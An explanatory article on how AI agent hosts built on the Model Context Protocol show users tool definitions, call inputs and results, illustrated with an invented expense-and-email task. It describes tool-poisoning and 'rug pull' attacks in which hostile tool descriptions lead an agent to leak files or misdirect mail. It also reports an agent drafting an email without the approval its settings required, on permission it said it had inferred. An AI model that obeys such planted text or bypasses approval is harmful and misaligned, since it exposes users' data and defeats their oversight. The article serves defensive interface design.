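# Showing users what an AI agent's tools are told, asked and return

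## What passes between an agent, its tools and its user

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that searches a calendar, queries a database or sends an email. The model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from when it writes its next words.

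The host application does this work around the model, and it is also the program the user sees, such as a chat app or a code editor. Most tools sit in separate programs called servers, which may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. Everything that travels between a server and the model passes through the host application, and the host's designers decide how much of it the user sees. Some hosts can display every message in full, while others show only a tool name, a one-line summary, or nothing before the final answer.

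The choice matters because agents act on people's behalf. If an agent misreads a database and emails the wrong figure to a colleague, the user is unlikely to trace the mistake without seeing what the database returned. There is experimental evidence on whether users look at such material when they have it and, separately, on whether looking helps them.

### The Model Context Protocol

Hosts and servers from different developers need a shared format for their messages. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). When MCP's maintainers announced the revision of 28 July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Those downloads come from developers and their build systems, so the figure doesn't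 measure the number of users.

The host application connects to each server through a separate small component called a client. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that many people use "client" loosely for the whole application. The component has no screen of its own, so when a rule in the MCP specification calls for "clients" to show something to the user, the host application has to do it.

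The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as design principles that a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host application, so only the host has the information to give the user a complete account of a task that involves several servers.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sorts what a server can offer into three kinds, based on who controls their use. The examples in the last column are invented.

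| What the server offers | Who decides when to use it | What an expenses server might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: a function to run | The model | A search of the user's expenses |
| Resource: data to read | The host application | The company's travel policy, as a file |
| Prompt: a ready-made instruction | The user | A `/monthly-report` command |

"Control" in this scheme means only deciding when something is used. The user picks `/monthly-report`, but the server supplies its wording, as the Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* makes explicit. That wording can enter the conversation under the role of "user", so someone who types the command may send the model a paragraph in their own name that they have never read. For resources, the Model Context Protocol specification allows the host application to let the user choose from a list or to attach documents automatically, based on its own rules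 or the model's selection. The model decides when to use tools, which can change things outside the conversation.

### One task from request to email

Suppose a user types, "What did I spend on travel in March? Mail the total to Dana." The host application is connected to two servers, one for expenses and one for mail, and it shows each tool call as a single grey line with the tool's name. The messages below follow the format in *Tools*, part of the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, but omit the fields for routing and versions. They are in JSON, a plain-text notation that labels every value.

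Work begins before the user types anything. The host application requests a list of tools from each server, merges the lists and makes them available to the model, as the Model Context Protocol documentation describes. For the expenses server, the list holds one tool definition:

```json
{
  "name": "search_expenses",
  "description": "Find the user's expenses by category and month.",
  "inputSchema": {
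    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "category": { "type": "string" },
      "month": { "type": "string" },
      "page": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["category", "month"]
  }
}
```

The model relies almost entirely on the definition to decide whether the tool fits the request and how to fill in the inputs, so a misleading definition can lead it to choose the wrong tool or inputs. The model received the full definition from the server, while the user saw at most the name `search_expenses` in a settings menu. The definition doesn't give the number of expenses per page.

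The model now writes a tool call. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the inputs that the model has filled in:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_expenses",
    "arguments": { "category": "travel", "month": "2026-03" }
  }
}
```

The host application intercepts the model's call and forwards it unchanged to the expenses server. The user sees a grey line reading `search_expenses`, without the category or the month, so they couldn't tell from it if the model had filled in March of the wrong year.

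The server answers with a tool result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": {
    "rows": [
      { "item": "flight", "usd": 420 },
      { "item": "hotel", "usd": 310 },
      { "item": "train", "usd": 95 }
    ],
    "total_rows": 5
  }
}
```

The result contains three rows, but the last field, `total_rows`, shows that five exist. The other two are on page 2, which the model never requested. The server's developer invented the `total_rows` field, since MCP allows any JSON value in this part of a result. A server should also send the same data as plain text, which the listing omits.

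What the model reads at this point depends on the host application. MCP covers the exchange of messages, but each developer decides how to use the model and manage its context. One host might pass on the whole result, another only the plain-text copy, and another a shortened version. Servers can also label parts of a result as meant for the user, the model or both. In the travel task, the host passed on everything, so the number 5 was in both the server's message and the model's context, but the user saw only one more grey line.

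The model then adds 420, 310 and 95 and replies that the user spent 825 dollars on travel in March. The addition is right. The answer is still unfounded, because two expenses never entered it, and on the screen it looks no different from a correct one. The second half of the request follows:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
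      "subject": "March travel",
      "body": "Total travel spending in March: $825."
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the host application asks for approval before it sends mail, in a dialog that shows these arguments. The user can check Dana's address and read the message, and both match the request. The dialog doesn't show that the 825-dollar total was calculated from only three of the five expense rows. The user clicks "allow", the mail server reports success, and Dana has an incomplete total. The mail server's developers could not have added a check for this, because their program never received the expense rows.

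### Full transparency

An interface is fully transparent if, at every step, what the server sends, what the model reads and what the user can inspect are the same. For an outgoing call, what the model writes, what the server receives and what the user can inspect must match. The complete message does not have to be in view all the time, so it can be collapsed into a grey line that the user can expand. A summary alone is not enough, however accurate, because the user has nothing to check it against.

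In the travel task, the server and the model had the same text and the user had almost none of it. But the model may also receive different text from what the server sent, and then showing users the server's message is not enough. For example, the expenses server might return all five rows, and the host application might cut the list to three to save space in the context but show the user the original five. The user would then see a complete and correct table that doesn't explain how the model arrived at 825.

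Full transparency is a standard for assessing designs, and a good design may deliberately depart from it. MCP's maintainers recommend that hosts validate tool results before passing them to the model. If a host removes a suspicious passage, the model receives a different version from the one the server sent, and most users would probably welcome that. Such a host comes closest to full transparency if it lets the user open both versions.

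Showing the model's reasoning cannot replace showing the tool messages. Many models write intermediate text before they act, and some hosts display it, but the model generates that text just as it generates the final answer. In the travel task it might read "I have all the March expenses, so I will add them up", which would leave the user more confident but no better informed. The tool result comes from another program, and the host application can copy it to the screen without passing it through the model. A user who sees `"total_rows": 5` above three rows can catch the mistake without knowing how the model reasoned. Reasoning text may still be worth having, since the messages don't include the model's reasons for picking one tool over another.

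### The interface rules in MCP and their force

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, applications SHOULD make clear which tools they expose to the model, show a clear visual sign when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts, so that there is "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". Under the security considerations on the same page, clients SHOULD also show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks, and SHOULD log tool use for audits. MCP's maintainers also write that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model."

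The capitalized words have technical meanings, which Bradner (1997) defined for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, provided the implementer first understands and weighs the full implications. A developer who ships a host application without confirmation prompts can therefore still follow the specification if they weighed the omission first, and nothing in the protocol tests whether they did.

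Bradner's conventions did not force the maintainers to choose SHOULD over MUST. Bradner reserves imperatives such as MUST for what programs need in order to work together, or for limiting behaviour that could cause harm, and warns against using them to impose a method on implementers. The first criterion favours SHOULD, because a host that shows its user nothing can still work with every server. But preventing harm would have been a legitimate ground for MUST, and the maintainers themselves cite data leaks as the reason for showing inputs. They also use MUST for a neighbouring safety rule, which says that clients MUST treat a server's annotations (its labels for how its own tools behave) as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

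The overview page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification sounds stricter, stating that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the page gives the key words their defined force only in capitals. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) explains that lower-case words keep their normal English meaning and that a text can be normative without the key words. The sentence about consent therefore carries some weight, though developers can reasonably disagree about how much. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

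The three passages also differ in scope. The overview covers any tool, the recommendation on confirmation prompts covers "operations", and the security list covers only "sensitive operations". In the travel task, the overview's wording would call for the user's consent to the expense search, but under the security list a developer could fairly ask for consent only for the email.

A larger gap is that the recommendations do not include showing the user a tool's results. They cover showing which tools the model has, when a tool has run, and its inputs, but not the full text of a tool definition. When a call fails, the maintainers recommend passing the error to the model so that it can correct itself, but they do not recommend showing the error to the user. A host application could follow all of these interface recommendations and never display `total_rows`. The introductory Model Context Protocol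 documentation comes closest to addressing this, listing activity logs with results among the features that applications can offer.

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, from November 2024, already had the same interface recommendations in the same words. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes for July 2026, most of them about how messages travel and none about what users should see. One of the nine changes how a server asks the user a question during a call. The server now returns an `input_required` result, the host application collects the answer, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Developers can use this to have a server ask for confirmation before it deletes something, but only if the host application displays the question.

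Many hosts have no such safeguard on either side. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) traces an ordinary tool call through fresh installations of 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 developer kits for building agents). Seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask the user before running the call. Thirty-two have no approval step by default, and only six of those show a server's own questions to the user by default. The developer kits inflate the total, since a developer who builds on one can add an approval dialog, but 16 of the 25 applications also run the call without asking. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* gives the example of NextChat, a chat application in which the function that runs a tool passes the request to the client without any check.

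By contrast, an earlier survey, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), found that Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline ask the user to confirm each call by default. They also display the tool's name, parameters and result, either collapsed or expanded. The two findings are compatible because four popular products are weak evidence about a broad collection of open-source projects. A user's protection depends heavily on which program they have installed. In any of those four, the user could see the `total_rows` field of the travel task with at most a click or so.

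## Showing what the server tells the model

Before the user of the expenses and mail servers types a request, the model's context can already contain text from both. In the travel task, the definition of `search_expenses` had a one-sentence description. A more careful developer might have written this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_expenses",
  "title": "Search expenses",
  "description": "Find the user's expenses by category and month. Returns three rows per page. If total_rows is higher than the number of rows, request the next page.",
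  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "category": { "type": "string" },
      "month": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Month of payment, as YYYY-MM."
      },
      "page": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["category", "month"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

With this text, the model would have had a good reason to request page 2. But it also defines `month` as the month of payment, so the total leaves out a hotel stay in March that the user paid for in April. The user never considered this distinction, and "What did I spend on travel in March?" could mean either. If the host application displays only the title, "Search expenses", the user can't find out which meaning the model used.

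### Who reads what

The server content that exists before any call includes more than tool definitions. The last column below is a rough guide, because hosts differ and the available comparisons mainly cover tools.

| Server content | Main reader | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tool title | User | The title, or the tool's name if it has none |
| Tool description | Model | Nothing, or the text on a settings page |
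| Input schema with parameter descriptions | Model and host software | At most the filled-in inputs when a call needs approval |
| Behaviour annotations | Host software | Nothing directly |
| The server's general instructions | Model | No recommended display |
| Prompt template | Model | A command name and a short description |
| Resource | Model | An entry in a list, or nothing if the host attaches it automatically |

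According to the Model Context Protocol developer documentation, the schema that defines MCP's messages reserves a tool's title for "UI and end-user contexts" and its name for use by programs. The schema calls the description human-readable, but the November 2025 text on docs.rs, a documentation site for programmers, adds that clients can use it to improve the model's understanding of the tool. The current Model Context Protocol specification also advises server developers that if a tool creates something temporary, such as a shopping basket, they should put its lifetime in the tool's description "so the model can see it". The advice doesn't mention telling the user, who may also want to know the lifetime.

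Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, found that the agent developer kits they examined insert tool descriptions into the model's context word for word, and that the protocol sets no limit on the descriptions' length. The same goes for parameter descriptions in the input schema. In the example above, the rule about payment dates appears only in a parameter description, so a host that showed the main description but not the schema would still hide the rule.

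A tool's annotations consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that hosts most often use these hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation, but that they knew of no client that displays the hints in its approval prompts. A user may therefore notice that one tool needs approval and another doesn't, without learning that the server supplied the reason.

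The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed how a server's general instructions reach the host application. It removed the opening handshake between client and server and added a request called `server/discover`, which every server must support. The protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes the `instructions` field in the response as optional natural-language guidance for language models on how to use the server. Its example is harmless ("This server provides weather and resource utilities."), but the field can hold any text. Clients don't have to send the request, so some hosts may never receive the instructions. The protocol's interface recommendations for tools don't cover these instructions. The response usually also includes the server's name and version, which the protocol does not verify, so a settings page that lists "Company Expenses" may be showing the name the server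 supplied.

Users first see a summary of a prompt template. The host application fetches a list with each prompt's name, short description and any inputs, and it receives the actual messages only when it requests a particular prompt. The description and the message don't quite match even in the Model Context Protocol specification's own example, where the list describes a prompt that asks the model to analyze code quality and suggest improvements, but the message only asks it to review the code. A template can also contain messages in the role of "assistant", which enter the conversation as if the model had written them. Hosts could avoid surprises by displaying the full messages before sending them.

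Resources also have descriptions, which an earlier revision of the Model Context Protocol schema compares to hints for the model. A user who picks the travel policy from a list at least knows that the model has it. If the host attaches the policy automatically, the user needs a visible sign that it did so and a way to open the text.

### The 2025 disclosure

A hostile developer can exploit the same gap. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) described an attack the company called tool poisoning, in which a server puts instructions to the model in the description of a harmless-looking tool. The model reads the whole description, while users typically see a simplified version. In a test with the code editor Cursor, the user asked for a trivial task, but the agent followed such instructions, read private files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked for confirmation,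 but its dialog did not show the tool's full inputs.

Invariant Labs then connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for email and a hostile one. The hostile server's description contained false rules for using the trusted server's email tool. The agent followed them and sent the user's emails to the wrong recipient, without needing to call the hostile tool.

This second experiment is a good reason to display tool definitions as well as calls. A complete list of the agent's calls would have named only the trusted mail tool. A user who opened the inputs could have spotted the wrong address, but could not have learned from the call why it was wrong or that the hostile server was involved. They might reasonably have blamed the mail server or the model.

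Invariant Labs called for interfaces to make tool descriptions visible and to use colours or separate elements to mark which parts the model reads. It also recommended pinning the version of a server and its tools, and setting stricter limits on data passing between servers. The company had a commercial interest in the problem because it develops security products for agents, including some that limit such data flows. Its experiments still show that a description can redirect an agent. However, the company did not test whether users would recognize a hostile passage on the screen, so the experiments don't show that displaying the description would have prevented the harm.

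### Seven host applications compared

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven host applications in November 2025. They connected each one to a server with hostile tool descriptions, typed a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and recorded what the agent did and what the interface displayed. The descriptions were meant to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, produce a deceptive link or run a script from the internet.

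The researchers also rated how well a user could see a tool's parameters. They registered tools with different numbers and lengths of inputs, triggered calls and took screenshots of the approval dialogs. They rated visibility "high" if all inputs and values were prominent, "partial" if the user had to scroll to see some of them, and "low" if the application hid them, cut them off or required extensive scrolling. The last column in this table shows the number of attacks the researchers classed as prevented.

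| Host application | Visibility of parameters | Automatic check of descriptions | Attacks prevented, of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Partial | No | 3 |
| Cursor | Low | No | 0 |
| Cline | High | Partial | 3 |
| Continue | Partial | No | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | 3 |
| Claude Code | Partial | No | 3 |
| Langflow | Low | No | 1 |

Huang and colleagues say much less about full definitions than about parameters. None of the six security features they rated is the visibility of descriptions. They remark in their introduction that Cline and Anthropic's command-line tool display descriptions on their configuration pages during set-up, and that important information becomes harder to see once the agent is running. They don't make clear whether the other five applications they compared ever show descriptions.

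The authors assigned all the ratings themselves, and at least one is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. They gave Cline the only "high", yet they also write that users must scroll sideways in its dialog to see complete values, which would make it "partial" on their scale. They acknowledge that their severity scores for threats, a separate part of the paper, are subjective, and it seems right to treat the visibility ratings with the same caution. The versions they tested are also about a year old, and the products may have changed.

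The two applications with low visibility, Langflow and Cursor, prevented the fewest attacks, but the study can't establish that visibility protects users. The researchers credit many of the successful defences to the model, which refused to follow the hostile text whatever the interface displayed. They describe the model as the same in every application except Gemini CLI, but their list of test versions includes a different Claude model for Langflow and a mix of default models for Cursor, so the model may account for some of those two applications' poor results. The researchers also operated the software themselves, so the study doesn't show what an ordinary user would have noticed in the same dialogs.

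### Definitions that change after approval

A server can change a tool's definition after the user has read it, so reading it once isn't enough. Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for a hostile server that replaces a harmless tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Honest developers also change definitions to fix errors or add features.

MCP has two mechanisms for keeping a host's copy of the tool list up to date. The first is a notice that the list has changed. The client opens a connection for notices and specifies which kinds to receive. A server that supports these notices SHOULD send one when its tools change, but a hostile server can choose not to send it. The notice doesn't include the new definitions, so the client has to request the list again.

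The second mechanism is a cache lifetime, which the July 2026 revision made compulsory for servers. A cache is a stored copy that saves the client from requesting the same list repeatedly. With each list, the server sends `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the copy as fresh. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) stresses that this is a hint and that the server may change the underlying data sooner.

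Suppose the user approves `search_expenses` at 10:00, just after the host has fetched the tool list with a lifetime of five minutes. At 10:02 the server's developer changes the definition. If the server sends a notice and the client has subscribed, the stored copy becomes invalid immediately and the client requests the new list. Without a notice, the host may keep using the old copy until 10:05 and then fetch the new list when it next needs one. In the meantime, the model could use the old definition while the server runs the new code.

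In both cases the new text reaches the model, and neither mechanism includes a step where the user sees it. Both exist to keep the list fresh, and a notice makes the unreviewed text arrive sooner. The lifetime doesn't guarantee that the list stays unchanged for any period. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, part of the documentation for the official Python developer kit, the kit sets the lifetime to zero by default, and clients can decide whether to honour it. With a lifetime of zero, a host may fetch the list every time it needs one, and any fetch could return a new definition.

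Change notices do not cover all of a server's content. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists four types of notice that a client can subscribe to: changes to the lists of tools, prompts and resources, and updates to particular resources. None covers the server's general instructions, so a client can find out that these have changed only by requesting them again. A prompt's messages could also change while its entry in the list stays the same.

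A host application can close most of this gap with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one letter produces a different one. When the user approves a tool, the host stores the hash of its definition. It recalculates the hash whenever it fetches the list, and if the two match, the user doesn't need to do anything. If they differ, the host withholds the tool from the model and displays the difference:

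```diff
 "month": {
   "type": "string",
-  "description": "Month of payment, as YYYY-MM."
+  "description": "Month of travel, as YYYY-MM."
 }
```

The user reads two lines instead of the whole definition, and can see that future totals will count expenses differently. The host must have kept the old text to show the change, since nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash.

The hash should cover parameter descriptions and annotations as well as the main description, or a change like the one above would go unnoticed. The host should calculate a separate hash for each tool, so that reordering the list doesn't raise a false alarm. The general instructions need their own hash. The messages in a prompt template can depend on what the user enters, so it makes more sense for the host to display the finished text before each use.

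The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't list a version number or a hash among the fields of a tool definition. *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that no standard mechanism guarantees that the model's current description matches the one a person reviewed, so each host's developers have to build that check themselves. They also can't fully rely on someone else's review, because a server may return different tools to users with different permissions.

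Huang and colleagues go further and propose cryptographic signatures on definitions and a rule that a server must register a tool again before changing its text. A signature would let the host confirm who issued a definition and that nobody else had altered it, but it would not stop a dishonest developer from signing a misleading one.

### Limits of displaying definitions

A description is the server's claim about its own tool. The developer of the expenses server could change the program to forward every query to another company without changing the definition. The hash would still match, and the user would still see "Find the user's expenses by category and month." If the server runs on the user's own computer, pinning the installed program to a specific version helps, as Invariant Labs recommended. The user has no comparable way to keep the code from changing when the server runs on someone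 else's machine.

Annotations have the same weakness. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, co-creator of the Model Context Protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The protocol's maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint, untrusted by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give it. As a precaution, a tool without annotations is assumed to be able to make destructive changes and reach outside systems. In practice, the maintainers write, most clients trust any server once it is installed and make no further distinction.

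If a host shows `readOnlyHint: true` as a green "read-only" badge, the user will probably assume the host has checked it. "The server describes this tool as read-only" would be more accurate. A false hint also gives no protection. For a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing, which restrict what a program can do regardless of its description.

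Reading definitions one by one also misses how they interact. Invariant Labs' second experiment worked because text from one server changed how the agent used another server's tool. The maintainers make a related point about annotations when they say that the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. Users can also miss text because some characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model, as Shaikh and Montaruli note. A host has to reveal these characters to show the full text.

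The amount of text is also a problem. Huang and colleagues cite a benchmark called MCPTox, whose developers worked with 353 tools on 45 live servers, or about eight tools per server. At that rate, a person with ten servers would have almost 80 definitions to review, which is nearly 4,000 words at just 50 words each, not counting any general instructions or prompts. This is only a rough estimate, because the servers people install may differ from those in a benchmark. Change detection considerably reduces later reading, but it doesn't shorten the first review.

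Software can do some of that first review, though not reliably. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 hostile test cases and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. For the person with ten servers, that would mean about six false alarms, and the scanner might still miss more than half of the hostile descriptions if they resembled the test cases. A scanner could help a user decide what to read first, but a clean result is weak evidence that a description is safe.

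Some agents now search for tools as they need them instead of loading every definition at the start, which saves space in the model's context. Users also have less to read if the host marks which definitions the model loaded. Without those marks, a settings page with all 80 definitions would show users what the servers offer, but not which definitions had influenced the current task.

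## Showing the inputs of a call before it runs

An approval prompt applies to a single call, such as an email to Dana with a particular total in it, whereas a tool definition applies to every call the model might make to a tool. The prompt is the user's last chance to stop the call before it has any effect. Products vary widely in how much of the call they let the user check at that point.

### From proposal to decision

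In the travel task, the model's call to `send_email` is only text until the host application forwards it. If the host's rules require approval, the host holds the call back and sends a request to its own interface. MUI's *tool approval*, documentation from a company that makes interface components for developers, gives a format for such requests. Applied to the travel task, it looks like this:

```json
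{
  "type": "tool-approval-request",
  "toolCallId": "call-2",
  "toolName": "send_email",
  "input": {
    "to": "dana@example.com",
    "subject": "March travel",
    "body": "Total travel spending in March: $825."
  }
}
```

The exchange pauses until the user answers. If the user allows the call, the host sends it to the mail server. If the user denies it, the mail server never receives it, and the host can report the refusal to the model, which may propose something else. Because the request contains the complete input, a host that displays only `send_email` omits the address and text, which it already has.

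The call ID ties the user's answer to one call, but it doesn't guarantee that the call runs with the inputs the user read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the software executes a different action from the one a person approved. The paper recommends binding the approval to the exact inputs and checking again if they change after the review. A host can do this by keeping a copy of what it displayed and comparing it with the outgoing call.

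That comparison fails when an input only points to something else. Suppose the user approves an email with the attachment `report.csv`, and another program rewrites the file before the email goes out. Every argument still matches, even though the attachment's contents have changed. To detect the change, the host would have to store a hash of the file's contents with the approval, as it can for tool definitions.

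Users can't always understand a call from its inputs, because some inputs are only IDs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no sessions, so its maintainers advise servers to keep something like a shopping basket under an ID, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back in later calls. If such a server also offered a `checkout` tool, an approval prompt could show its exact arguments, `{"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"}`, and the user still wouldn't know what they were about to buy.

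Binding is further complicated when the server asks the user a question during a call, because the repeated call that carries the answer has a new request number. A host that ties approval to the request number has to ask for approval again, while one that ties it to the tool and its original inputs can let the repeat through. The host's developers have to decide whether a click on "allow" approves a single request or the tool with those inputs.

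### Which calls lead to a prompt

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm write actions by default, and it treats every tool as a write action unless the server annotates it with `readOnlyHint`. A dishonest developer could therefore avoid the default prompt by marking a tool that deletes data as read-only.

The coding agent from Snowflake, a data company, examines the call itself. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code Desktop v1.15.0 release notes*, it analyses each statement in SQL, the language used to query and change databases. It runs read-only queries without asking the user, and shows a separate dialog for each statement that changes data, tables or access rights. A false label from a server would not affect whether the user is asked, but a query that reads far more than the user wanted would still run without a prompt.

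The code editor VS Code leaves more of the choice to the user. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels: the user's own approval rules, a second language model that judges each call and refers doubtful ones to the user, and no prompts at all. Even at the first level, the user may not see a prompt for a terminal command when a rule requires approval, because the software that runs the Copilot agent can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it applies the user's rules.

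Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found a less visible exception when they tested five commercial agents in May and June. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's console showed the call tagged `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

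The tag is good evidence that the application did not require approval for that call. Claude's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generated it afterwards. Michael and Roesner concluded that the application sometimes uses a language model as an unannounced reviewer, though they could not inspect its closed code. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be prompted every time. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, required approval for every action that its permission settings covered.

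Approval prompts are nonetheless common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found some form of approval during a task in 15 of 21 production agents as of April. Approval steps were far less common among the open-source hosts in *When Neither Side Confirms*, but those figures describe default settings, whereas Wang and colleagues counted every product that offers the feature at all.

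### Forms of the prompt

Once a host does ask, its designers have several ways to present the call. The examples below are invented.

| Form | What the user would see for the email | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | "Allow `send_email`?" | That some email is about to go out |
| Raw arguments | The JSON input, as in the request above | Every input, for users who can read the format |
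| Rendered preview | The email laid out as Dana would receive it | The same inputs, unless the preview omits a field |
| Difference | Old and new lines, if the call edits a saved draft | Exactly what the call would change |
| Editable arguments | A form with the address and text filled in | Every input, with a chance to correct it |

Many products combine a short title with details that the user can open. VS Code's *Use tools with agents* tells users to expand the tool details and review the inputs before they allow a call. *User authorized actions* (2025), from Amazon Web Services' design guidelines, the Cloudscape Design System, puts the tool's name in the title and a short explanation below it, with an optional expandable section for the parameters. In its example, the explanation under `list_pull_requests` says that the tool only reads, a claim that a host might simply copy from the server's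 definition.

The guidelines treat terminal commands differently from tool parameters. A command of up to about 40 characters goes in the title, and a longer one appears in full in the body of the dialog, because the user should be able to verify what will run. An SQL statement can do as much damage as a terminal command, but when the agent sends it through a tool called `execute_sql`, the statement is a parameter, so a designer could follow the guidelines and still leave it out.

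For one-off actions, Cloudscape recommends something closer to a rendered preview. Its dialog for a software release names the service, version and destination, and adds that the user has 24 hours to return to the old version. A dialog for deleting three databases names all three and warns that other services still depend on two of them. The tool call would probably contain only the databases' names, so the warning must come from another source, and the user can't tell from the dialog whether the host checked it or the agent supplied it.

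The server's developer knows what the inputs mean, and ChatGPT lets developers supply visual components for their tools. But according to OpenAI's documentation, when a call needs approval, ChatGPT withholds its inputs from the component until the user has approved it. A likely reason is that the component belongs to the outside developer, who could otherwise receive data from a call that the user then refuses. The host therefore has to draw the preview itself, even though it may know the tool only from its definition.

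VS Code now lets users edit a tool's inputs in fewer places. In December 2025, VS Code's *Use tools in chat* explained how to change them in the confirmation dialog. The current instructions describe the general and terminal dialogs as read-only, and tell users who want different inputs to reject the call and tell the agent what to change. Users can still edit inputs in some extensions and in an older way of running agents that VS Code will remove in February 2027. Correcting one letter in an address is quicker than asking the agent to redo the call. However, an edited call no longer matches what the model wrote, so the host must tell the model about the change, or the model will continue as if its own version had run.

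### How far one approval reaches

A prompt may show the inputs of one call but let the user approve many more. Cloudscape's dialog, for example, lets the user allow a tool once, for the current chat or always. The last two options spare people repeated prompts, which wear down attention, but later calls then run with inputs that the user hasn't seen.

The risk depends on how narrow a standing approval can be. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, a user can approve an exact terminal command or any command that begins with a prefix such as `npm run build`. Approval to fetch pages from `https://example.com` doesn't extend to its subdomains, and approval to read a file doesn't include editing it. In Zed, another code editor, standing approvals for MCP tools apply to the whole tool, according to its *tool permissions* documentation. A user who chose "always" for the email to Dana would also have approved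 sending any other text to any other address.

Users may also be unable to revoke an approval. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke that access within the application. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

### When Cursor stopped showing the inputs

In mid-2026, users of the code editor Cursor could no longer see the inputs of a tool call before approving it. One of them described the problem in the forum thread *Reading content of mcp tool calls*. The user had connected Cursor to Supabase, a database service, and was used to reading each SQL statement before allowing it. In version 3.12.17, built on 17 July, the prompt for `execute_sql` showed only the tool's name and the buttons. The user found this only "mildly annoying" because the connection was restricted to reading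 data, but could not imagine allowing changes to the database without seeing the statements.

A Cursor staff member replied that they had reproduced the fault. A recent change to the display of tool calls had removed the inputs from the approval prompt, and no setting could restore them. In a similar thread, *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, staff called the problem "a known regression, not intended" and confirmed that the details reappeared only after the call had run, by which time the database had executed the statement.

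Staff gathered the reports in a main thread, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, which began with a complaint about version 3.10. One user wrote that they could only make the agent announce its plan first or "approve and pray". Another found that when Cursor's automatic reviewer blocked a call and referred it to the user, the prompt showed the reviewer's summary but not the document the agent wanted to create. Staff acknowledged that Cursor's documentation still described an arrow for opening the arguments, although the arrow had disappeared. Users still had the problem in version 3.15.6, built on 6 August. After another day of builds, one user welcomed a fix in 3.15.12, an early test version.

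The complaints in the threads come from people who noticed the fault, so they can't show how many users it affected or how many kept clicking "Run". Staff reproduced the fault, so it is real. An earlier thread, *Missing Tool Name in Agent Approval Dialog*, described a similar problem in a version from January 2026, whose prompt showed only "Skip" and "Run", without the tool's name or inputs.

Until the fix, staff advised users to keep risky tools on manual approval and to have the agent state the exact SQL in the chat before calling the tool. This helped a little, but users saw the agent's account of the inputs rather than the inputs themselves. The model writes the SQL in the chat and the SQL in the call separately. If it had changed a condition between the two, or if hostile text in its context had caused it to show one statement and send another, the approval prompt would have looked the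 same.

### Harm that the inputs don't reveal

A complete and accurate display of the inputs can still leave the user unable to judge a call. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One of the documents the agent reads, a note from a vendor, contains hidden instructions. Following them, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file. In the format of the travel task, the call might look like this:

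```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
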